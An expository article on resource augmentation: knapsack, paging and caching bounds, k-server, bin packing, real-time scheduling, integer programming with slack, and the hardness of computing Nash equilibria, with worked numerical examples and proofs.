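# Resource augmentation in approximation algorithms and equilibrium computation

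## What resource augmentation means

Resource augmentation is a way of judging an algorithm by giving it somewhat more of a resource than the problem allows and comparing its result with the best possible solution that has only the original amount. The resource can be memory, processor speed, the capacity of a network link, the number of bidders in an auction or the number of seats in a university course. Theoretical computer scientists first made such a comparison in 1985, for computer memory, and the name came later, from work on scheduling. Researchers now use similar methods for markets and games, where it may be unclear whether a stable outcome exists or can be found.

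### Measuring an algorithm against the optimum

The goal in an optimisation problem is to find the best permitted solution, such as the shortest delivery tour or the most valuable cargo a van can carry. Constraints determine which solutions are permitted, and solutions are ranked by a single number, their cost or value. Algorithms often miss the best solution because finding it would take too long or because some of the information arrives too late.

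Computer scientists usually describe the shortfall by its worst case. The approximation ratio of an algorithm is the largest ratio, over all inputs, of the algorithm's cost to the lowest possible cost on the same input. When the goal is to maximize a value, they invert the ratio, so that 1 is still perfect and larger numbers are worse. An online algorithm must make irrevocable decisions while the input is still arriving. Its competitive ratio is the same worst-case ratio, measured against the optimum computed with the whole input known in advance.

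Such ratios hold on every input, without any assumption about which inputs are typical, but a single bad input can determine the ratio. Tim Roughgarden's textbook chapter *Resource Augmentation* (2020) gives the example of a cache, a small fast memory that holds k pages of a larger slow one. Whenever a program requests a page that is missing from the cache, the system has to fetch it and throw another page out. For any deterministic rule about which page to throw out, some request sequences force a fetch at every step, while an optimum that knows future requests fetches at most one page in every k steps. The competitive ratio is therefore at least k. This bound conflicts with what engineers observe, because taken literally it suggests that a cache is useless and that online rules do worse relative to the optimum as the cache grows.

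### The definition, and one extra kilogram

Let A(R, x) be the cost of an algorithm on input x when it has an amount R of the resource, and let OPT(R, x) be the lowest cost that any solution can reach with that amount. The algorithm has a resource augmentation guarantee with factors s and c if

A(sR, x) ≤ c · OPT(R, x) for every input x.

Setting s = 1 gives the ordinary approximation ratio. For a maximization problem, the condition becomes A(sR, x) ≥ OPT(R, x) / c. Extra resources can only help the optimum, so the condition is easier to meet when the algorithm is compared with the optimum for R instead of sR.

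The same inequality also appears in the literature as a bicriteria approximation, a guarantee with one number for the loss in value and another for how far the solution exceeds a constraint. For example, a planning algorithm whose plans cost at most 1.1 times the optimum and overrun a time limit by at most 5 per cent has the guarantee (1.1, 1.05). Under resource augmentation, the larger cache is in place before the algorithm starts, whereas a bicriteria algorithm returns a solution that exceeds the stated limit, and its user has to judge whether that is acceptable.

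For example, suppose a knapsack holds 10 kilograms and there are two items. The small one weighs 1 kilogram and is worth 2, and the large one weighs 10 kilograms and is worth 10. A common greedy rule packs items in order of value per kilogram, from highest to lowest, and skips any that no longer fit. It packs the small item first, which leaves 9 kilograms, too little for the large one.

| Capacity (kg) | Greedy value | Optimal value |
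|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 11 or more | 12 | 12 |

With a capacity of 10 kilograms, the optimum is worth 5 times as much as the greedy solution. Replacing every 10 in the example with a larger number raises this ratio without limit (1,000 gives a ratio of 500), so the greedy rule has no finite approximation ratio. If the capacity in the original example is 11 kilograms instead, the greedy rule packs both items for a value of 12, which is more than any selection can reach with 10 kilograms.

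One kilogram is enough here only because the small item weighs so little. If it weighed 3 kilograms and were worth 6, the greedy rule would need a capacity of 13. Doubling the capacity is always enough. If the original capacity is W, any item heavier than W can be discarded, since the optimum could not pack it. The greedy rule then fills a knapsack of capacity 2W with the remaining items. If they all fit, no other load can be worth more. Otherwise, the first item that does not fit weighs at most W, so the items already in the knapsack weigh more than W together. These items have the highest value per kilogram, so no load of W kilograms or less can be worth more. The greedy rule therefore has a guarantee with s = 2 and c = 1.

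That sounds better than it is for someone who owns a 10-kilogram knapsack and cannot get a larger one. For that person the guarantee only means that the greedy load is worth at least as much as the best 5-kilogram load. In the example the best 5-kilogram load is worth 2, a fifth of what 10 kilograms could have carried. (Knapsacks also have an easy repair that needs no extra capacity. One compares the greedy load with the single most valuable item that fits and keeps the better of the two, which always secures at least half the optimum.)

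### Two curves and a recipe

Roughgarden illustrates the difference between the two kinds of guarantee by plotting cost against the amount of the resource for a fixed input, with one curve for the algorithm and another for the optimum. Both curves fall as the resource grows. A good competitive ratio requires the vertical gap between them to be small at every resource level. Near the lowest workable level the curves can be very steep, and two steep curves that are close horizontally may be far apart vertically. A resource augmentation guarantee requires, roughly, that every point on the algorithm's curve be close to some point on the optimum's curve, so a small horizontal gap is acceptable. The knapsack table shows the same effect, with values that rise instead of costs that fall. Its two columns differ only at 10 kilograms, and one extra kilogram of capacity is enough for the greedy algorithm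 to match or beat the optimum at the original capacity.

Is this a fair comparison? Roughgarden himself raises the complaint that it sets apples against oranges, since the optimum has perfect foresight and an artificially small cache. He gives two answers. One is that a curve with a limited range can be steep in only a few places, so that at most resource levels the guarantee turns into an ordinary one between equals. His other answer is a recipe for designing a system:

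1. Estimate the resource level at which the optimum performs acceptably.
2. Scale the resource up by the factor s in the guarantee.

Estimating how well an optimal policy would perform can be easier than solving the full design problem, because the estimate ignores the choice of algorithm. Suppose an engineer finds that an optimal policy with a cache of 1,000 pages would fetch a page on 1 per cent of requests. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan proved in 1985 that a simple online rule with about twice the cache makes at most about twice as many fetches, so 2,000 pages will keep the rate near 2 per cent or below.

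The word "acceptably" matters here because, as Roughgarden warns, matching the optimum is useful only when the optimum is good in absolute terms. If the optimal policy had to fetch a page on 60 per cent of requests, a bound of twice that rate would exceed 100 per cent and rule nothing out. The recipe also assumes that more of the resource can be bought, which is plausible for memory but much less so for hospital beds or hours in the day. Like other worst-case guarantees, this kind uses no model of the data, so it applies to every input but ignores whatever an analyst might know about the inputs that actually occur. Resource augmentation can be combined with a probabilistic model, as in the work on auctions that Roughgarden points to.

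### Fast algorithms and hard problems

In the cache example, the algorithm is limited because it doesn't know future requests. In other problems, the algorithm knows the whole input but has limited computing time.

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. Exponential time means growth like 2ⁿ. Quasi-polynomial time lies in between, growing like n raised to a power of log n. For n = 1,000, n³ has 10 digits, n to the power log₂ n has about 30, and 2ⁿ has 302.

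The class NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku as an illustration, since filling in the grid can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Fortnow, 2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. Tens of thousands of problems are equivalent to this one, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Whether they have fast algorithms is the open question of P versus NP, and most computer scientists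 expect that they don't.

The claim that NP-hard problems need exponential time rests on a further conjecture, the exponential-time hypothesis, though introductions to the subject often give it as the meaning of "NP-hard". The hypothesis is false. OpenAI published a proof of this in October 2026, which Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The new algorithm decides whether a logical formula with n variables, built from clauses of some fixed length, has a satisfying assignment. Apart from a polynomial factor, its running time is 2 to the power O(n log log n / √log n). This grows more slowly than 2 to the power cn for any fixed c > 0, but much faster than any polynomial. The result does not change which problems are NP-hard, but lower bounds that assumed the hypothesis are no longer supported.

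Finding the best load for a knapsack is NP-hard. With doubled capacity, the greedy rule matches the value of the best load at the original capacity, and it does little more than sort the items. The extra capacity compensates for having no known fast algorithm that finds the best load.

### Games and equilibria

A game may have no single cost to minimise, because each player pursues their own payoff. A normal-form game consists of a finite list of actions for each player and a table of every player's payoff for each combination of actions. All players choose at once. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's actions, and a pure strategy puts all the probability on one action. A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more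 than ε by doing so.

In *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2017) describes two friends who choose a restaurant without consulting each other. Alice gets a payoff of 2 if they meet at the Italian restaurant and 1 if they meet at the Thai one. Bob's payoffs are reversed, and both get 0 if they miss each other. Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium, each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3. Given Bob's strategy, Alice expects 2 × 1/3 = 2/3 from the Italian restaurant and 1 × 2/3 = 2/3 from the Thai one, so she has no reason to change, and the same holds for Bob. They miss each other with probability 5/9, and their expected payoffs add up to 4/3, compared with 3 in either of the other equilibria.

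One possible benefit of extra resources in a game is better equilibria. The usual measure of equilibrium quality is the price of anarchy, the ratio between the cost of the worst equilibrium and the lowest possible total cost. A resource augmentation bound on quality compares the equilibrium of a better-equipped system, such as a road network with wider roads, with the optimum of the original system.

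Whether a solution exists is a separate question. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has an equilibrium in mixed strategies. Without randomisation, there may be no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, for any pair of pure strategies, at least one player would rather switch. Prices that balance supply and demand may also not exist when the goods are indivisible, like houses. *Nash Equilibria in Auctions with Pacing Strategies* (2026) gives a recent example from auctions in which each bidder chooses one multiplier that scales her bids on all items. Some of these auctions have no pure equilibrium, even an approximate one, because some bidder can always gain by switching, and that gain may grow in proportion to the number of items. In such settings, a little extra capacity or slack could be enough for a solution to exist.

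An equilibrium may be hard to compute even when it is guaranteed to exist. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method is known for general games. Complexity theorists describe this difficulty with a class called PPAD rather than with NP-hardness, because NP-complete problems are typically yes-or-no questions, whereas every finite game has an equilibrium, and a proposed equilibrium can be checked quickly. The model problem for PPAD is a network of one-way arrows, with at most one arrow into each point and at most one out of it, and a given point where a path starts. The path must stop somewhere, so another endpoint exists. But the network has exponentially many points, a short program gives only the neighbours of one point at a time, and no polynomial-time method is known for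 finding another endpoint.

A problem is PPAD-hard if it is at least as hard as this search. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-hard, and so is finding an ε-approximate one if ε has to shrink like an inverse power of the number of actions. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) cites this gap between existence and computation as a reason to study looser kinds of equilibrium. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues, 2023) loosens the definition by restricting the comparator, the strategy against which a player's payoff is measured. Players need only do as well as the best deviation that spreads its probability over many actions. This handicap on the comparator is part of the definition of equilibrium, and it makes equilibria easier to compute.

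Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of computing a Nash equilibrium matters for real players. Daskalakis and colleagues quote the computer scientist Kamal Jain: "If your laptop can't find it then neither can the market". Roughgarden is more cautious. He argues that intractability may not be the worst defect of the Nash equilibrium, since a game with several equilibria already leaves open which one to expect. Even a fast algorithm would not show that real players reach an equilibrium, because people do not choose their moves by solving linear programs.

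## Paging with a larger cache, 1985 to 2002

Sleator and Tarjan made their 1985 comparison for paging, the problem of managing a cache that holds k pages. A page fault is a request for a page that is not in the cache, and the goal is to minimize the number of faults. Evicting a page before a fault requires it cannot reduce this number, so a paging rule only has to choose which page to evict at each fault.

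László Bélády's 1966 rule evicts the page whose next request is furthest in the future, and no other rule makes fewer faults on any sequence. An operating system cannot follow this rule because it does not know what the program will request, but the rule gives the optimum for the comparison.

The least-recently-used rule, LRU, instead evicts the page whose latest request is furthest in the past. This works well because most programs have locality of reference, meaning they tend to soon reuse pages they have just used. First-in first-out, FIFO, evicts the page that has been in the cache longest, however often the program uses it. According to Roughgarden, on real request sequences LRU does better than FIFO and not much worse than Bélády's rule.

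### A loop of 101 pages

The lower bound of k on the competitive ratio of deterministic rules has a short proof. Suppose a program uses k + 1 pages, one more than the cache holds. At least one page is always missing from the cache, and since the rule is deterministic, an adversary can predict which one and request it next. The rule then faults on every request. On the same sequence, Bélády's rule evicts the page whose next request comes latest, so the program requests each of the other k − 1 pages in the cache before it returns to the evicted one. Bélády's rule therefore faults at most once in every k requests.

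Even an ordinary program can make LRU perform badly. Suppose the cache holds k = 100 pages and the program loops through 101 pages in a fixed order. At each fault, LRU evicts the page that the program will request next, so it faults on every request. Bélády's rule with the same cache faults on one request in 100.

The ratio of 100 is correct, but it is a poor guide to choosing a cache because it grows with the cache's size. Young (1994) measured paging rules on typical request sequences and found that they performed much better than their worst-case ratios suggest. The loop is also weaker evidence against LRU than it seems, because with one more page of cache, LRU would load each of the 101 pages once and never fault again.

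There are several ways around the lower bound. If the adversary has to fix the sequence in advance, the best rule that makes random choices has a ratio of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k, or about 5.2 for k = 100, according to the survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2026). The survey also covers rules that use machine-learned predictions of each page's next request to imitate Bélády's rule. Sleator and Tarjan kept the rules deterministic and the sequences arbitrary, but gave the comparator a cache of only h pages, where h ≤ k.

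### The bound and its proof

Let LRU(k) be the number of faults that LRU makes with k pages of cache, and OPT(h) the number that Bélády's rule makes on the same sequence with h pages. As Sleator and Tarjan (1985), in *Amortized Efficiency Of List Update and Paging Rules*, proved, every request sequence satisfies

LRU(k) ≤ k / (k − h + 1) · OPT(h) + h.

The final h accounts for the start of the run, when the two caches may hold different pages. It becomes negligible on long sequences that keep causing faults.

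Roughgarden proves the bound with an additive term of k instead of h. The proof cuts the sequence into b blocks. The first block ends just before the program requests its (k + 1)th distinct page. The second block starts with that request, and the count of distinct pages starts again from there. The remaining blocks are formed in the same way.

LRU makes at most k faults in a block, because the block contains requests for at most k distinct pages and LRU faults at most once on each. After a request for a page, LRU keeps that page until the program has requested k other distinct pages, which cannot happen before the next block. Over all b blocks, LRU(k) is therefore at most bk.

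For the smaller cache, the proof shifts each block by one request. The shifted block leaves out the original block's first request, for a page p, and takes in the first request of the following block. It contains requests for k distinct pages other than p. Just after the request for p, the comparator's cache holds p and at most h − 1 other pages, so at least k − (h − 1) of the k pages are missing. Each of them costs a fault, whatever the comparator knows about the future. There are b − 1 shifted blocks, and so OPT(h) ≥ (b − 1)(k − h + 1). Putting the two bounds together,

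LRU(k) ≤ bk = k + (b − 1)k ≤ k + k / (k − h + 1) · OPT(h).

For example, when k = 3 and h = 2, the sequence A B A C D B D A C splits into the blocks A B A C and D B D A, and the last C starts a third. After the first request for D, a two-page cache holds D and one other page. The next requests, B, D, A and C, include three distinct pages besides D, so even an optimal eviction rule faults at least twice. LRU, with three pages, faults at most three times per block, so the factor is 3/2.

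The following table shows the factors the bound gives for a cache of 100 pages. The last column uses the earlier loop of 101 pages, on which LRU makes 100 faults per 100 requests.

| Comparator's cache h | Factor k / (k − h + 1) | Comparator's faults per 100 requests on the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 90 | 100/11 ≈ 9.1 | 11 |
| 50 | 100/51 ≈ 1.96 | 51 |

The comparator reaches the figures in the last column by keeping h − 1 useful pages through each stretch of 100 requests and passing every other page through its one remaining slot. The loop therefore attains the bound in every row.

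Most of the improvement comes from the first few pages. Removing 10 pages from the comparator's cache reduces the factor from 100 to about 9, and removing another 40 reduces it to just below 2. Sleator and Tarjan observe that for any c > 1, LRU makes at most c times as many faults as an optimum with a fraction 1 − 1/c of its cache, apart from the additive term. The factor now depends on the ratio of the cache sizes, and the absurd prediction about larger caches disappears. Against an optimum with half the memory, the factor stays below 2 at every cache size.

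Sleator and Tarjan also proved that no deterministic online rule has a smaller factor. For k = 100 and h = 50, the adversary first requests 51 pages that are in neither cache. These pages and the 50 that the comparator held at the start total 101, so the online rule's cache always lacks at least one of them. For each of the next 49 requests, the adversary picks one of the 101 pages that is missing from that cache, which brings the online rule to 100 faults. The comparator makes only 51 faults because it knows the last 49 requests in advance and keeps the pages they need. The adversary can repeat this indefinitely.

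### Rules that the bound cannot tell apart

The theorem does eliminate some bad rules. One is last-in first-out, which evicts the page that entered the cache most recently. If a program nearly fills the cache and then alternates between two new pages, this rule keeps evicting the page the program will request next. It faults on every one of these requests, while an optimal algorithm with room for only two pages would stop faulting once it had loaded both. Sleator and Tarjan give a similar counterexample for the rule that evicts the least frequently used page.

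FIFO has the same guarantee as LRU, and the proof needs only a slightly different division into blocks. Flush-when-full, which empties the entire cache whenever it needs room for one page, has the same guarantee too. An engineer would be unlikely to choose that rule, but it also faults at most k times per block. The block argument counts distinct pages and ignores how often a program returns to each one, although LRU's practical advantage comes from those returns. The factor also doesn't predict the fault rate on a typical program, since it must hold for loops like the one above.

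### Unlike caches, and Young's reply

A more basic objection is that the comparison is between caches of different sizes. Someone with a 100-page cache wants to know how many extra faults result from not knowing future requests at that size, and a comparison with a 50-page optimum does not answer that. On the loop, LRU's fault rate of 100 per cent looks tolerable beside the 50-page optimum's 51 per cent, but a 100-page optimum would have had a rate of 1 per cent.

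Such a loss occurs at only a few cache sizes. On the loop, LRU with k ≤ 100 pages makes 100/(101 − k) times as many faults as an optimum of the same size. This ratio exceeds 10 only for the nine sizes from 92 to 100. With smaller caches, the optimum does nearly as badly as LRU, and with 101 or more pages, LRU has no faults after the first pass.

Young showed that every request sequence behaves somewhat like this. In Young (1994), the guarantee for almost all cache sizes was either a ratio of order log k or an insignificant fault rate. The later theorem of Young (2002), in *On-Line File Caching*, removes the dependence on k. It has three parameters: n is the largest cache size under consideration, δ is the share of sizes one is willing to write off, and ε is a fault rate low enough to ignore. For every request sequence, all but at most δn of the sizes k from 1 to n satisfy at least one of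 two conditions:

- LRU(k) ≤ c · OPT(k), where c = (e/δ) ln(e/ε) and e ≈ 2.718
- LRU(k) ≤ ε times the number of requests

Both caches in the first condition have the same size. LRU doesn't use the parameters, and the theorem holds for all ε and δ between 0 and 1. Young calls such a rule loosely competitive.

The second condition is unusual because guarantees in this field are nearly always relative to an optimum. Young defends it by arguing that a program spends most of its time computing once the fault rate is far below the time for one machine instruction divided by the time to fetch a page. A poor ratio to the optimum then no longer matters.

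### Good and bad cache sizes

Roughgarden's version of the proof is easy to follow with numbers, such as n = 1,000, δ = 1/10 and ε = 1/1,024. A cache size k is bad if adding ten pages cuts LRU's faults by more than half, and good otherwise.

For a good size, the Sleator–Tarjan bound with caches of k + 10 and k gives, apart from the additive term,

LRU(k) ≤ 2 · LRU(k + 10) ≤ 2 · (k + 10)/11 · OPT(k).

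The algorithm is now compared with an optimum that has the same cache size rather than a smaller one, which introduces a factor of 2. For cache sizes up to 1,000, the total factor is at most 184.

If we list the bad sizes in increasing order and select the 1st, 11th, 21st and so on, each selected size is at least ten pages larger than the one before. LRU never makes more faults with a larger cache, so its faults more than halve from each selected size to the next. By the 101st bad size they have more than halved ten times, so fewer than one request in 1,024 is a fault. Only the first 100 bad sizes, a tenth of the 1,000, have no guarantee.

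For other parameters, the number of extra pages is δn / log₂(1/ε), which yields a factor of order (1/δ) log(1/ε). The argument works because the fault rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, so it cannot halve many times before it is negligible. In his own proof, Young counts as bad only the sizes that fail both conditions, and shows that the cost falls by a factor of e over each group of them. He doesn't assume that a larger cache never hurts, so his theorem also covers FIFO, which a larger cache sometimes hurts.

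The result covers every rule with the Sleator–Tarjan factor, including Landlord, which Young designed for caching web files that differ in size and retrieval cost. Landlord gives each file a credit equal to its retrieval cost. When it needs space, it deducts rent from the credit of every cached file in proportion to the file's size, and evicts those with no credit left. When all files have the same size and cost, LRU, FIFO and flush-when-full are special cases of Landlord.

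As a reply to the objection, I think the theorem is better in form than in its numbers.

 

With the parameters above, c is about 216. This is no improvement for a cache of 200 pages, where the ordinary ratio is 200, but it is far below the ordinary ratio of a million for a cache of a million pages. Reducing ε raises c only slowly, because c depends on the logarithm of ε. At ε = 1/100,000, c is still only about 340. Young also proved that the formula for c is within a constant factor of the best possible for Landlord, whose factor must exceed about 11 at the original parameters. His proof uses sequences on which flush-when-full does badly but LRU is nearly optimal, so LRU's own factor may be much smaller. He left open whether LRU beats FIFO by this measure.

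The reply also relies on the assumption that nobody has chosen the requests to perform badly at a particular cache size. This is reasonable for ordinary programs, but an attacker who knows that a machine has 100 pages of cache can run the 101-page loop.

### Extra servers

Paging is a special case of the k-server problem, in which k servers stand at points of a metric space, a set of points with a distance between any two. Requests arrive at points one by one, a server must move to each, and the goal is to minimize the total distance travelled. When all distances are equal, the servers act as cache slots and the points as pages. The k-server conjecture, from 1988, is that a deterministic online algorithm can achieve ratio k in every metric space, as in paging. Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński proved it in *The k-server conjecture is true* (2026).

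In general, extra servers don't help as much as extra cache does. In *Unbounded lower bound for k-server against weak adversaries*, Bienkowski, Byrka and colleagues (2019) constructed a tree-shaped space in which every online algorithm has a ratio of at least order log log h against an optimum with h servers. The bound holds however many servers the algorithm has, even if it makes random choices.

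Distance makes this problem different from paging. A spare cache slot is equally useful for every page, but a spare server in a remote part of the tree has to travel before it is useful. In the construction, the adversary places equal groups of servers in several subtrees and, in each phase, moves one group to a new subtree. The online algorithm cannot tell which subtree the adversary has left, and requests keep arriving wherever the algorithm has the fewest servers, so it has to keep moving servers back and forth. This is the attack on paging with groups of servers in place of pages, and the adversary repeats it at smaller scales inside each subtree. An algorithm can escape by bringing in many more servers than the adversary uses, but the distance they travel counts against it, and the adversary then moves to an empty region and starts again.

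The result rules out a universal constant, but log log h grows so slowly that it doesn't imply large ratios at realistic sizes. Some standard algorithms have far larger ratios, even with extra servers. *Tight bounds for Double Coverage against weak adversaries* (2018) shows that Double Coverage, which moves the nearest unobstructed servers towards a request at equal speed, has a ratio of exactly k(h + 1)/(k + 1) on trees. Against an optimum with 50 servers, its ratio is 50 when it has 50 servers and about 50.5 when it has 100. *The (h, k)-Server Problem on Bounded Depth Trees* (Bansal, Eliáš and colleagues, 2016) changes the speeds so that servers leave crowded regions faster. On trees of any fixed depth, the resulting algorithm has a constant ratio whenever it has a fixed percentage more servers than the optimum. For arbitrary metric spaces, the proof of the k-server conjecture guarantees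 a ratio of h, which an algorithm achieves by leaving its extra servers idle.

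## Packing and integer programming with slightly larger capacities, 1987 to 2026

The goal in bin packing is to pack a list of items with sizes between 0 and 1 into as few bins of size 1 as possible. The whole list is known in advance, unlike the requests in paging, and the difficulty is limited computing time.

Even a crude rule such as Next Fit uses at most twice the optimal number of bins. Next Fit fills one bin until the next item does not fit, then closes that bin and opens another. The bound follows because any two successive bins together hold more than one bin's capacity, as Sanders and van Stee note in *Bin packing and scheduling*.

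### Why 3/2 is a barrier

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for bin packing has an approximation ratio below 3/2, a theorem in Harald Räcke's lecture slides. The proof starts from partition, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

The numbers 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 add up to 30 and split into 6 + 9 and 3 + 5 + 7, so items of these sizes fit into two bins of size 15. The numbers 3, 5, 6, 8 and 8 also add up to 30, but no group of them adds up to 15, so they need a third bin. An algorithm with a ratio below 3/2 must use only two bins whenever two are enough. Its output would therefore show whether any given list of numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums.

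The barrier comes from inputs that need very few bins, since one extra bin hardly changes the approximation ratio when the optimum is large. Räcke describes polynomial-time algorithms that use at most (1 + ε)OPT + 1 bins for any fixed ε, and another that uses at most OPT + O(log² S) bins, where S is the total size of the items.

Slightly larger bins help with small inputs. With bins of size 16 instead of 15, the second list fits into two bins, as 3 + 5 + 8 and 6 + 8.

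### Packing into bins of size 1 + ε

Hochbaum and Shmoys (1987) turned this observation into a general method in *Using Dual Approximation Algorithms for Scheduling Problems*. An ordinary approximation algorithm for bin packing respects the bin size but may use too many bins. A dual approximation algorithm uses no more bins than the optimum for size 1, but may fill each bin up to 1 + ε. This is a resource augmentation guarantee with s = 1 + ε and c = 1. The method generalizes ideas from their earlier paper, *A Bin Packing Problem You Can Almost Solve by Sitting on Your Suitcase*.

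For ε = 0.2, the algorithm has four steps:

1. Set aside the small items, those below 0.2.
2. Round every other size down to a multiple of 0.04, which leaves 21 possible sizes: 0.20, 0.24 and so on up to 1.
3. Pack the rounded items into as few bins of size 1 as possible.
4. Restore the true sizes and put each small item into any bin whose load is at most 1, opening a new bin only if there is none.

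(Hochbaum and Shmoys divide the range from 0.2 to 1 into 25 equal intervals instead, with the same argument.)

Step 3 uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from a table of answers to smaller problems. The table has one entry for each combination of item counts across the 21 sizes. To fill in an entry, the algorithm tries every way to fill one bin, looks up how many bins the remaining items need, and adds one to the smallest result. Each rounded size is at least 0.2, so a bin holds at most five items, and there are only 179 ways to fill one, however many items the input contains.

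Rounding takes less than 0.04 off each item, so a bin with at most five large items has a true load below 1 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.2. A small item only goes into a bin with a load of at most 1, which also keeps the load below 1.2.

The algorithm also never uses more bins than the optimum. Smaller items are easier to pack, so step 3 needs no more bins than an optimal packing of the true sizes. If step 4 opens a new bin, every other bin already holds items of total size more than 1. With m bins in use, the total size of all items is then more than m − 1, so any packing into bins of size 1 needs at least m bins.

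Suppose there are six items of size 0.35 and six of size 0.15. Their total is 3, and an optimal packing exactly fills three bins, with two items of each size in every bin. The algorithm rounds 0.35 down to 0.32 and puts three of these items into each of two bins, giving each bin a true load of 1.05. Both bins are then over 1, so the small items go into a third bin, which has a load of 0.9. Five items of size 0.239 come closer to the limit, since the algorithm rounds them down to 0.2 and packs them together, for a true load of 1.195.

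The method works because rounding shrinks the search space and the extra capacity absorbs the rounding error. In general, a bin holds at most 1/ε large items and rounding reduces each item's size by at most ε², so the error per bin is at most ε. Planning algorithms apply the same method to the costs of successive decisions.

### What the larger bins cannot do

The smaller search space is still large. With 105 large items, five of each rounded size, the table has 6²¹ entries, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. For general ε, the running time is of order (n/ε)^(1/ε²), which is polynomial for each fixed ε but has an exponent of 100 at ε = 0.1. Hochbaum and Shmoys concede that the scheme is impractical. For ε = 1/5, they designed a separate algorithm that packs the items in five stages, using rules such as pairing an item of size at least 0.6 with the largest item that fits beside it. This takes time proportional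 to n once the items are sorted by size.

Even with the larger bins, no scheme can run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε unless P = NP. In the example with bins of size 15, an ε below 1/15 allows no overfilling, because the sizes are whole numbers. A scheme that remained fast for such small ε would solve the problem exactly, but bin packing is NP-hard even when all the numbers are small.

### Turning extra capacity into an ordinary guarantee

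Hochbaum and Shmoys were mainly interested in scheduling n jobs on m identical machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. A schedule that finishes by time d is the same as a packing of the jobs into m bins of size d. Their algorithm guesses a deadline d and runs the dual algorithm for bins of that size. If the result has more than m bins, no schedule can meet the deadline, and the next guess is later. Otherwise, the packing is a schedule that finishes by (1 + ε)d, and the next guess is earlier. Each round halves the range of possible deadlines.

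The resulting schedule uses the original machines and is within a factor of about 1 + ε of the optimum. The extra bin capacity only makes the schedule longer, because bin size represents the schedule length being minimized. This was the first approximation scheme for the problem with any number of machines. The best earlier polynomial-time algorithm they knew of had a ratio of 72/61, or about 1.18.

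In *Buy-at-Bulk Facility Location on Trees*, Nematollahi and Vaz (2026) consider customers at the nodes of a tree-shaped network. A planner chooses where to open facilities and buys cables to connect every customer to one. Each customer's demand must fit on a single cable along each edge it uses. As with bin packing, getting within a factor below 3/2 of the lowest cost is NP-hard, even with one type of cable and a network in which every edge meets at a central node. If the cables can carry 1 + ε times their capacity, an algorithm matches the lowest cost. Its running time is polynomial for a fixed ε and a fixed number of cable types, but the exponent grows with that number. As in bin packing, the solution can be converted into one without overloading, here at a cost of at most twice the optimum, because a second cable of the same type can take the excess.

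### Recurring tasks on faster processors

In bin packing, the load of a bin is the sum of its item sizes. *A PTAS for Static Priority Real-Time Scheduling with Resource Augmentation* (Eisenbrand and Rothvoß, 2008) extended the method to a scheduling problem where a sum is a poor guide to whether tasks fit on a processor. (PTAS stands for polynomial-time approximation scheme.) A task with running time c and period p releases a job every p time units, and each job must finish before the task releases the next. On each processor, tasks with shorter periods interrupt those with longer ones. The goal is to assign the tasks to as few processors as possible. When all periods equal 1, this is bin packing with item sizes c.

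For example, suppose one task runs for 1 unit in every 2, and another for 2 units in every 5. Together they use 1/2 + 2/5 = 90 per cent of a processor, and both always meet their deadlines. But if the first task takes even slightly longer, the second misses its deadline, even though the processor is idle later.

For every fixed ε, the scheme of Eisenbrand and Rothvoß runs in polynomial time and uses at most (1 + ε)OPT + 1 processors of speed 1 + ε, where OPT is the optimal number at speed 1. It rounds the periods up to powers of 1 + ε. When it checks a task, it counts tasks with much shorter periods only by their average load, and tracks individual interruptions only from tasks with similar periods. The average misses at most one job of each short-period task, and these jobs are brief compared with the period of the task being checked, so a processor of speed 1 + 2ε makes up for them.

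Small tasks are harder to pack than small items. A processor may have no room for another small task once its load is slightly above ln 2 (about 69 per cent), so adding small tasks greedily could waste nearly a third of the capacity. The scheme instead bundles small tasks with the same period and treats each bundle as one task. If every task has a load of at least ε, the bundling is unnecessary and the algorithm uses only OPT processors.

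Without extra speed, the problem is harder than ordinary bin packing. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a schedule of n tasks on at most OPT + n^(1−δ) processors for any fixed δ > 0, whereas polynomial-time algorithms for bin packing can keep the excess to a squared logarithm. The proof takes k copies of a hard packing problem and gives each copy a slightly different period. Every task has a load of about a third, and three tasks can share a processor only if their periods are equal. The copies therefore cannot use each other's spare room, and if one copy cannot be packed perfectly, the k copies together need at least k/2 extra processors.

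This construction depends on tiny differences between the periods. At speed 1 + ε, tasks from copies with nearby periods can share a processor, so the argument fails. But with equal periods the problem is still bin packing, so unless P = NP, no algorithm can use only OPT processors of speed 1 + ε and run in time polynomial in both n and 1/ε.

### Integer programs with few constraints

Knapsack problems and many scheduling problems are special cases of integer programming. The goal is to choose a list x of n whole numbers that minimizes a linear cost wx, subject to the linear constraints Hx = b and the bounds ℓ ≤ x ≤ u. The matrix H has one row for each of the m constraints, and Δ is the largest absolute value of any entry in H. In a knapsack problem, m is 1 and Δ is the weight of the heaviest item.

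Brinkop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation algorithms for integer programming with resource augmentation*, proved that for every small ε > 0 an algorithm can find whole numbers x between ℓ and u such that

- the cost wx is at most OPT, the lowest cost of any solution that satisfies the constraints exactly
- each constraint is off by at most εΔ.

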